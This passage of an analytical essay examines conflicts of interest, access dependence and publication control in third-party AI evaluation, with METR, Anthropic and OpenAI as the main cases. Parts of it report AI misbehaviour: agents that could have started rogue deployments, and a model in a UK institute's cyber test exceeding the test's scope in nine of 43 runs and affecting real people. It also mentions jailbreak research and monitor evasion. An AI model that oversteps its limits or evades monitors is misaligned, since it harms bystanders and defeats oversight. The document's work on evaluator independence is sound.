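According to its list of supporters, METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's initial investment round in 2021. It has also received money from Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt took part in the same round. So METR can refuse all company money and still have donors who own, or once owned, part of a company it assesses.

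Such donors may not want milder reports. Tallinn has spent years funding work on the danger that AI could cause human extinction, and a donor like that may be more annoyed by a report that misses a danger than by one that lowers Anthropic's value. For the tie to soften a finding, the donor would have to care more about the shares than about the purpose of the gift, and the evaluator would have to know this and act on it. Bak-Coleman does not claim to have shown any of that. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind environmental inspectors, and argues that legitimacy depends on the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it. He borrows METR's own test for conflicts, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many reasonable outsiders probably would, and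 that loss of trust is harmful even if every finding is sound.

### Jobs and friendships

METR disclosed in its report that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 had been in talks with the company about a job. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the disclosure, the person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, because the standard has no question about pending offers.

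A job offer can be worth far more to an individual than a contract is to an organisation, particularly at a company that is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. But it is hard to guess which way an offer would have biased the team's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. A high figure would reflect well on the company's researchers and might please investors, but it would also suggest that the company was closer to a dangerous threshold. METR estimated that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled, and nothing public suggests that the job talks affected this estimate.

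The second colleague's review was a sensible precaution. It could catch a wrong calculation or an unfair reading of an interview, but would be less likely to catch a question the first person never asked or an odd result they decided not to follow up.

Past jobs are much more common than pending ones. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Another had advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credited them as a contributor to its published safety account of GPT-4o. They later co-wrote an evaluation of several GPT-4o behaviours for Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

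A former employee may go easy on old colleagues or may have left after a quarrel with them, so any bias could again run in either direction. Shares give an evaluator a clearer incentive to be lenient, because their owner loses money when a bad report lowers the company's value. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. She had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, though she later understood from lawyers that it was unlikely to be enforceable.

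The usual defence of hiring evaluators from AI companies is that hardly anyone else can do the work. People learn how a frontier model is trained, and where to look for evidence of problems, mostly by working at a company that trains one. METR's autumn team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. Excluding one person from a team that small would remove a large part of its expertise, and a rule excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past four years could leave some assessments with nobody competent to run them.

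Recusal therefore works best when only one person has the tie and someone else can take over. It cannot remove a tie that the whole organisation has, such as free tokens or a major donor. Disclosure covers both kinds, but readers must still work out how much to discount a finding, and in cases like the job offer they cannot even tell in which direction the tie might have biased it. Higher pay at the evaluator would also help by making a company's offer less tempting. METR seems to be trying this, judging by a cyberforensics job that flyingpenguin mocks it for advertising at $402,048 to $578,583 a year.

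Friendships are harder to regulate by policy than financial ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites these statements and concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, which would generally treat an auditor as conflicted after living with or dating someone they were auditing.

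The evidence on personal ties is mixed. A few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference to the biased agents in the laboratory, but factory auditors who returned to the same site reported fewer violations. Among AI evaluators, METR has come closest to admitting such an effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. METR was describing its relationships as an organisation, not personal friendships.

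### A secret sponsor and a flattering leaderboard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians to test AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

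Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until about the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

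The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's higher score came from a different version of the model and an earlier selection of problems, and OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. FrontierMath is a proven case of a company controlling what an evaluator could disclose about its funding, but nobody has proved that the money or the access raised OpenAI's score.

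Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few large companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Choosing the best of 27 scores is the ratings-shopping problem that Bolton and colleagues modeled, with 27 opinions instead of two or three. If all 27 versions had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score about two standard deviations too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

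Every vote may have been honest, but Meta's result misled people because Meta chose which model the voters saw. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place, and the version that the public could download later came in 32nd. Picking the best of several versions is also how engineers improve a product, and some versions were better than others. The site's operators replied to the study that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that new votes after a release reduce the effect of a lucky start. The critics had a conflict of interest as well, since several of them worked for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

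### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. The employer or the tool's vendor picks and pays the auditor. The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but they allow audit fees.

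The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Lawyers in discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires the employer to publish the ratios, but not to stop using a tool that does badly.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working in this new market, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors. Interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. After industry lobbying, the city had narrowed its definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered their software exempt.

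In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Nearly all of the published audits gave ratios above 0.8. This could be because employers with bad results did not publish them, because auditors shaded their figures, or because only employers with fair tools sought audits. The study could not distinguish these explanations, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and a missing report does not prove a violation.

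The state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog, reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

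None of this shows that an auditor softened a finding to please a client. The law gave companies easier ways to avoid bad publicity, such as declaring themselves exempt, withholding data or publishing nothing. An AI company that can decline an assessment has similar options, and while those options remain, they may weaken oversight more than a dishonest evaluator would.

### Do money and attention reward alarming results?

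Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that many incentives push evaluators towards dramatic findings, not the overly mild ones that all of these worries assume. Frightening new abilities get attention in the press and on social media, so evaluators look for them and promote the results. Developers benefit too, because a model that could help a hacker looks powerful, and they can choose which results to feature. Leicht thinks a headline is almost as good when a model misbehaves 1% of the time as when it does so 50% of the time, so measuring the rate carefully earns an evaluator little attention.

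The same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. Leicht also mentions Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting a California AI safety bill and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks's conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill lost political support because of it. These ties give evaluators an interest in more testing, and so in alarming results, because a long run of reassuring reports would make testing look less urgent.

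News coverage of METR's autumn assessment fits part of this argument. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reported all of these figures, but its headline included only "about twice as fast". METR had called the estimate highly uncertain and listed reasons why the true figure could be higher or lower.

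METR does not seem to publish only alarming results, though. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. That result was among its most widely discussed, which may mean that the press rewards surprise more than alarm. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. In the autumn assessment, it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model.

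Leicht's point about developers is more convincing for findings that a model is powerful than for findings that its developer cannot control it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and then used a high score to introduce a new model, as the argument predicts. But a company has reason to dislike a finding that its monitor misses attacks or that its risk report does not support its conclusion, and it is hard to see how the company would gain from one.

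The two pressures would not necessarily cancel out. In the same report, an evaluator could exaggerate what a model can do, which pleases both journalists and the developer, and be too lenient about the developer's safeguards.

Exaggeration can also damage evaluators' credibility, as Leicht himself describes. If evaluators keep sounding alarmed and companies release the models anyway without disaster, sceptics will cite those earlier warnings when a serious one comes. An organisation that hopes to survive for years therefore has some reason to avoid false alarms, although a warning that leads a company to fix the problem can look like a false alarm afterwards.

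Leicht gives a plausible account of incentives but does not systematically compare results. Testing the account would require a list of every evaluation an organisation had run, including unremarkable ones it never wrote up. Researchers could then check whether alarming results were more likely to be made public, and whether unflattering results about safeguards were less likely to be.

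## Does the need for continued access change what evaluators say?

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs the company's permission to test a model before release. METR is in this position, and its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 includes an unusually direct account of how needing permission affected its work.

### What METR conceded to the companies

METR ran the assessment as a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access that included their internal models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and information on how staff used and monitored the models. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

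No company had the right to approve that public report. METR had needed such approval for some earlier evaluations, so this made it more independent. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It explained that the need for good relations had shaped the design of the process and smaller decisions within it.

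The biggest concession was a "silent exit", which let a company leave the pilot for any reason, without the public being told, until it approved the release of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. Bond issuers in the model by Bolton and colleagues have the same advantage, because they see a rating before they pay to publish it. Four companies stayed to the end, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

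There was a reason to offer the exit. The process had no established template, so the companies were agreeing to an inspection without knowing what it would involve or reveal. If leaving had meant public embarrassment, some might have refused to join, and outsiders would have learned less about the agents inside those companies.

METR also set what it called a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, which may make those claims less convincing even if they still hold. It did not tell readers where those details had been removed.

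METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because, it said, the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A commenter on METR's summary took this to mean that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. That reading is a little too harsh, because a claim had to fail on both counts before METR dropped it, and leaving out something the evidence does not support is not softening. But it matters whether METR was equally strict with flattering claims. If it kept weak praise and cut weak criticism, the report would be tilted even though METR could defend each decision.

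Finally, METR tried to avoid striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Its June progress report described the companies' monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without ranking them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in his notes on third-party risk assessment, lists the Frontier Risk Report as an assessment that deliberately made comparison very hard. In his view, comparisons put pressure on the companies that do worst, but they also give every company more reason to keep its secrets. METR accepted less public pressure on the companies to learn more from them. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it meant METR did not identify the company with the weakest monitoring.

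METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what assessors and the public can see. Its admission that relationships affected the process is strong evidence, since METR had nothing to gain by making it up, but its assurance that the conclusions were unaffected is weaker. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people knew that their role had biased them but estimated the effect at about an eighth of its real size. METR may be better than laboratory volunteers at judging its own bias, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

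Readers could check more of an evaluator's work if they saw the evidence. Cotra argues that when evaluators publish the facts and methods behind a conclusion, companies find it much harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". Readers who have those facts and methods can disagree with the conclusion. The redactions in METR's pilot therefore made it harder to judge the decisions that METR had admitted to.

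### Invitations, data and time

The commenter under METR's summary also wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A company can take advantage of this without asking for a milder report.

AI companies choose which evaluators to invite. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they either opt in to an outside evaluation or commission and pay for one, and they control the terms in both cases. Some do not usually disclose whom they work with. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Outsiders who don't know that an evaluator worked for a company won't notice when the company stops inviting that evaluator.

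The company also decides what the evaluator can see. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Its staff could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. METR later insisted that it had not "audited" either model and had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

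In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* stated that evaluators rarely, if ever, received chains of thought, training data or basic documentation of how a company had trained a model. METR's pilot began the next month with access to raw chains of thought from four companies, so access can improve quickly when companies want it to. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), poor access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one.

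In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The company had gone from allowing months to allowing days, according to Chivers's (2025) summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes got less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester calling the change "reckless".

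OpenAI disputed the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to time saved by automated tests. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the released model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, as The Decoder reported. Because automation lets testers do more in a day than they could in 2023, the amount of testing has fallen less than the time spent on it.

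METR had a similar experience that spring. In February 2025 it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. In April it wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* publicized the remark. TechCrunch then corrected the article because METR had not meant that it got less time for o3 than for o1, an earlier model. The correction appears in a reprint, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

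Short tests favour mild results. An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so once, however quickly, but failing to do so shows little without a long and serious attempt. If a team has a 10% chance each working day of finding a particular weakness, its chance of finding it within d days is 1 − 0.9^d, or 41% after one week, 79% after three and 96% after six. These numbers are invented, and real teams tend to find easy weaknesses early, but a company that cuts the test from six weeks to one will get a clean report far more often. The report would still be honest if it disclosed how short the test was, as METR did with o3.

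Companies sometimes give more time than they promised, as OpenAI did for the investigation of its July accident.

Finally, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. OpenAI's embedded assessments, agreed in November 2026, have a fixed scope or length. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. The first phase of METR's work covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), although METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to a further METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

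METR could be writing up one assessment while OpenAI is still deciding on the next. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce the pressure from repeated work. An evaluator that knows its turn is ending has less to lose, unless it hopes for another turn later.

Anthropic's stated policy is that its independent evaluators must be operationally as well as financially independent. An organisation that mainly tests unreleased models probably could not fully meet the operational condition, no matter who pays its staff.

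### Public institutes without a right of entry

Government institutes do not need a company's fees and would survive losing access to one company, but they have mostly relied on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither company was legally required to sign. In Europe, the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access* points out that the Code does not explain what this means in practice.

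A British case from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has punished an institute. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The report was also awkward for the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time.

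Anthropic's refusal to submit its latest model to a British institute, presumably the same one, became public about five weeks later. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident alongside an independent report by the institute (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The timing of the refusal could suggest retaliation, but the company and the institute were evidently still talking to each other in October. The dates alone are compatible with either a penalty or an unrelated reason for refusing.

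### Should a refusal count against the company?

Shlegeris describes two options for an assessor who rates several companies when one refuses to provide information. The assessor can give that company a bad score or make a best guess from whatever is public, but both options have serious drawbacks.

Suppose three companies' security deserves scores of 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and an assessor who is denied access guesses the average, 6. The weakest company then gains three points by refusing. If the assessor instead gives every company that refuses a 1, the weakest company does better by cooperating. But the strongest might refuse for a legitimate reason, such as protecting details that would help an attacker. It would then score 1 instead of 9, and everyone who worked there would know the score was far too low.

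This has happened on a small scale. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the site less credible or usable. He thinks such scores are easiest to discredit among a company's own employees, who can see more of the evidence. An assessor would particularly like to persuade those employees.

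The assessor's best guess should take the refusal into account. If weak companies refuse more often than strong ones, a company that refuses is probably worse than average, and the assessor should guess below 6. This reduces the reward for hiding, but weak companies can still benefit from refusing as long as some strong companies also refuse, because the assessor can't tell them apart. The assessor could also publish the estimate and the refusal separately, so that readers learn both what the assessor believes and that the company withheld the evidence.

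All of these options require the assessor to name the company that refused. To get companies to take part, METR had given up the option of naming any that took the silent exit. It therefore lost its main way to penalize refusal.

### Researchers who never had permission

Many people test AI models through ordinary accounts, without any agreement with the developer. They have no working relationship to protect and do not need to submit a draft. But testing a model's safeguards often means jailbreaking it (tricking it into doing what it was trained to refuse), and developers' terms of service have commonly forbidden this. Researchers who do it anyway risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, as Adan and colleagues also note.

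*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and proposed that companies make two public commitments to protect people who evaluate and red-team AI systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by several of the same researchers, states that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection, and that companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

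Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. It would waive the terms of service that prohibit their research, treat the research as authorised under US anti-hacking law, and make no claim under the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

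The technical safe harbour deals with account bans. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeals process, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. This protection matters because a company can stop a study without taking legal action. Its automated filters can suspend an account in the middle of an experiment, possibly without anyone at the company knowing that the user was a researcher.

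Developers have reason to be cautious, because someone extracting instructions for a weapon and someone checking whether a model will provide them may type the same thing, and criminals could claim to be researchers. The proposal handles this by protecting only people who follow the company's rules. But a company could write those rules narrowly, or decide appeals in its own favour, and still say that it offered a safe harbour.

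*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) backed protections for AI researchers like those that software security testers already have. These would help researchers test publicly available models, but would not give anyone access to models before release. They might also affect what researchers test more than what they report, because a doctoral student who fears a ban may never run the experiment.

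### Critics who kept their access

If companies routinely withdrew access to punish criticism, evaluators who published unwelcome findings would have trouble regaining it. METR works with the same companies repeatedly, so its record provides several tests of this.

| What METR published | What happened later |
|---|---|
| April 2025: it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time | OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol before release, in June 2026 |
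| 8 May 2026: Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion | Anthropic gave its staff employee-like access in October |
| 19 May 2026: agents at four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments | Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it further access within months |
| 26 August 2026: an investigation of OpenAI's July accident, with the limits on its access | OpenAI signed an agreement for embedded assessment in November |

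METR also stayed blunt after Anthropic let it further in, as its November review of the company's July models showed.

This is good evidence that a prominent evaluator can criticise a company and keep working with it, but weaker evidence about evaluators in general. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to give outsiders access, and journalists would have noticed if either had cut off METR after a harsh report. A small, little-known firm has no such protection. METR also might have kept its access partly because of the concessions it made in the spring. If so, its record shows that companies tolerate a critic who avoids comparing them with each other and seldom disputes redactions.

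Evaluators who lost access may be impossible to identify. Suppose ten evaluators criticise a company, which quietly drops four of them, and those four then have nothing new to publish about it. Someone who later looks up the company's current evaluators will find six critics, all with access, and may conclude that criticism is harmless. Confidentiality agreements may prevent the dropped evaluators from speaking up, and complaining in public could put off other companies. If evaluators soften their findings because they expect to be punished, companies have no need to punish them. A perfect record of renewed access could therefore mean either that companies accept criticism or that evaluators hold it back.

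Comparing evaluators who need access with evaluators who do not would help answer this question. Shlegeris writes that Redwood is mostly free of this dilemma, because losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A Redwood researcher joined METR's investigation at OpenAI, but they published a joint report, so readers cannot compare what each would have written alone.

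Evaluators can test downloadable models without the developer's permission, so their findings on these models offer another comparison. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it compared them by name with American ones and published a harsh verdict, whereas METR had avoided such comparisons. However, CAISI is an American government body and DeepSeek competes with American companies, so politics may explain the harshness just as well as CAISI's not needing access from DeepSeek. A fairer test would have one evaluator apply the same methods to downloadable models from companies it relies on for other access and from companies it doesn't.

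## Who decides what the public may read of an AI evaluation?

An evaluator who gains access to a company and finds something unwelcome still has to get the finding published. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had given up the right to veto reports by at least some of their evaluators, but they still had considerable control over what evidence those evaluators could publish.

### What the agreements allow

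Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not. It cannot veto the reports of the six METR employees who began working in its offices in October, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

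OpenAI announced its terms a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their own terms in some detail.

| Agreement | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove or delay? | What may the evaluator say about redactions? |
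|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | No | Narrow redactions of sensitive information | METR's policy is to disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | Unclear, but they have more limited rights to publish than METR | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Only findings based on talks with employees, if OpenAI won't confirm them and Apollo can't establish them independently | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; OpenAI can request a delay | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |
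| OpenAI and Transluce | Only results on models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released | Intellectual property and other non-public information; OpenAI can request a delay | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | No general veto | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | No general veto | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | Unclear |

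Apollo's rule against removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable is useful, but OpenAI could usually remove an embarrassing number by citing confidentiality instead, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns about an unreleased model is confidential. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms, the redactions can even cover the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions.

The rule about employees is more unusual. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since the engineer may be wrong and a careful evaluator would want confirmation anyway. But when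 Apollo can't verify the claim itself, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether an allegation against OpenAI can be published.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week exercise, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, so if the worst behaviour appears only in one of those, the public will read about the better-behaved released models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over redactions to the same committee.

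Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses, but OpenAI can benefit from the work even if the public reads little about it.

Some delays in publication protect the public. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker time to fix it before they publish, and OpenAI's protocol includes similar "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a working method of evading a monitor, but less sense for a judgement that the company's safety tests are inadequate. Such a judgement is of little use to an attacker, and it is most useful to readers while the company still relies on those tests.

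The right to describe restrictions has already had some effect. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessments' narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo had disclosed that its staff would have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approached them and was not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

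In December, while the pilot was still under way, Apollo complained publicly that it was too narrow. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo's eventual report is mild, readers will know that its limited access may be part of the reason.

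### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative case so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If each model helps build the next, a company's systems could improve faster than anyone can check them.

The work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

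METR's small team worked on the assessment until 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

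Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence was the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, which METR estimated at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The confidence interval around the 1.9 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include and what to assume about task difficulty. Other assumptions about difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave a much wider range of estimates.

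METR got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

METR then estimated how much of the increase was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. Other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR's subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Taken literally, this means that if progress was twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring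 was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji reactions on how many times faster the best internal model made them at their work. The October average was about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

Readers therefore know the result of an emoji poll but can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. For example, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors). That analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue, which matters at least as much as its current size.

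METR's list of what it could and could not discuss was of limited use to readers, because describing some of the missing material clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic had told the public something about the same acceleration in August. According to its risk report for February to July, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this, along with the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products.

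METR had also read a private version of the report, which was worded less confidently. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through figures in the private version and found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

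The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not learn that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed two. Leaving out that possibility softened the finding under the definition used for evaluators, though nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead.

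In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

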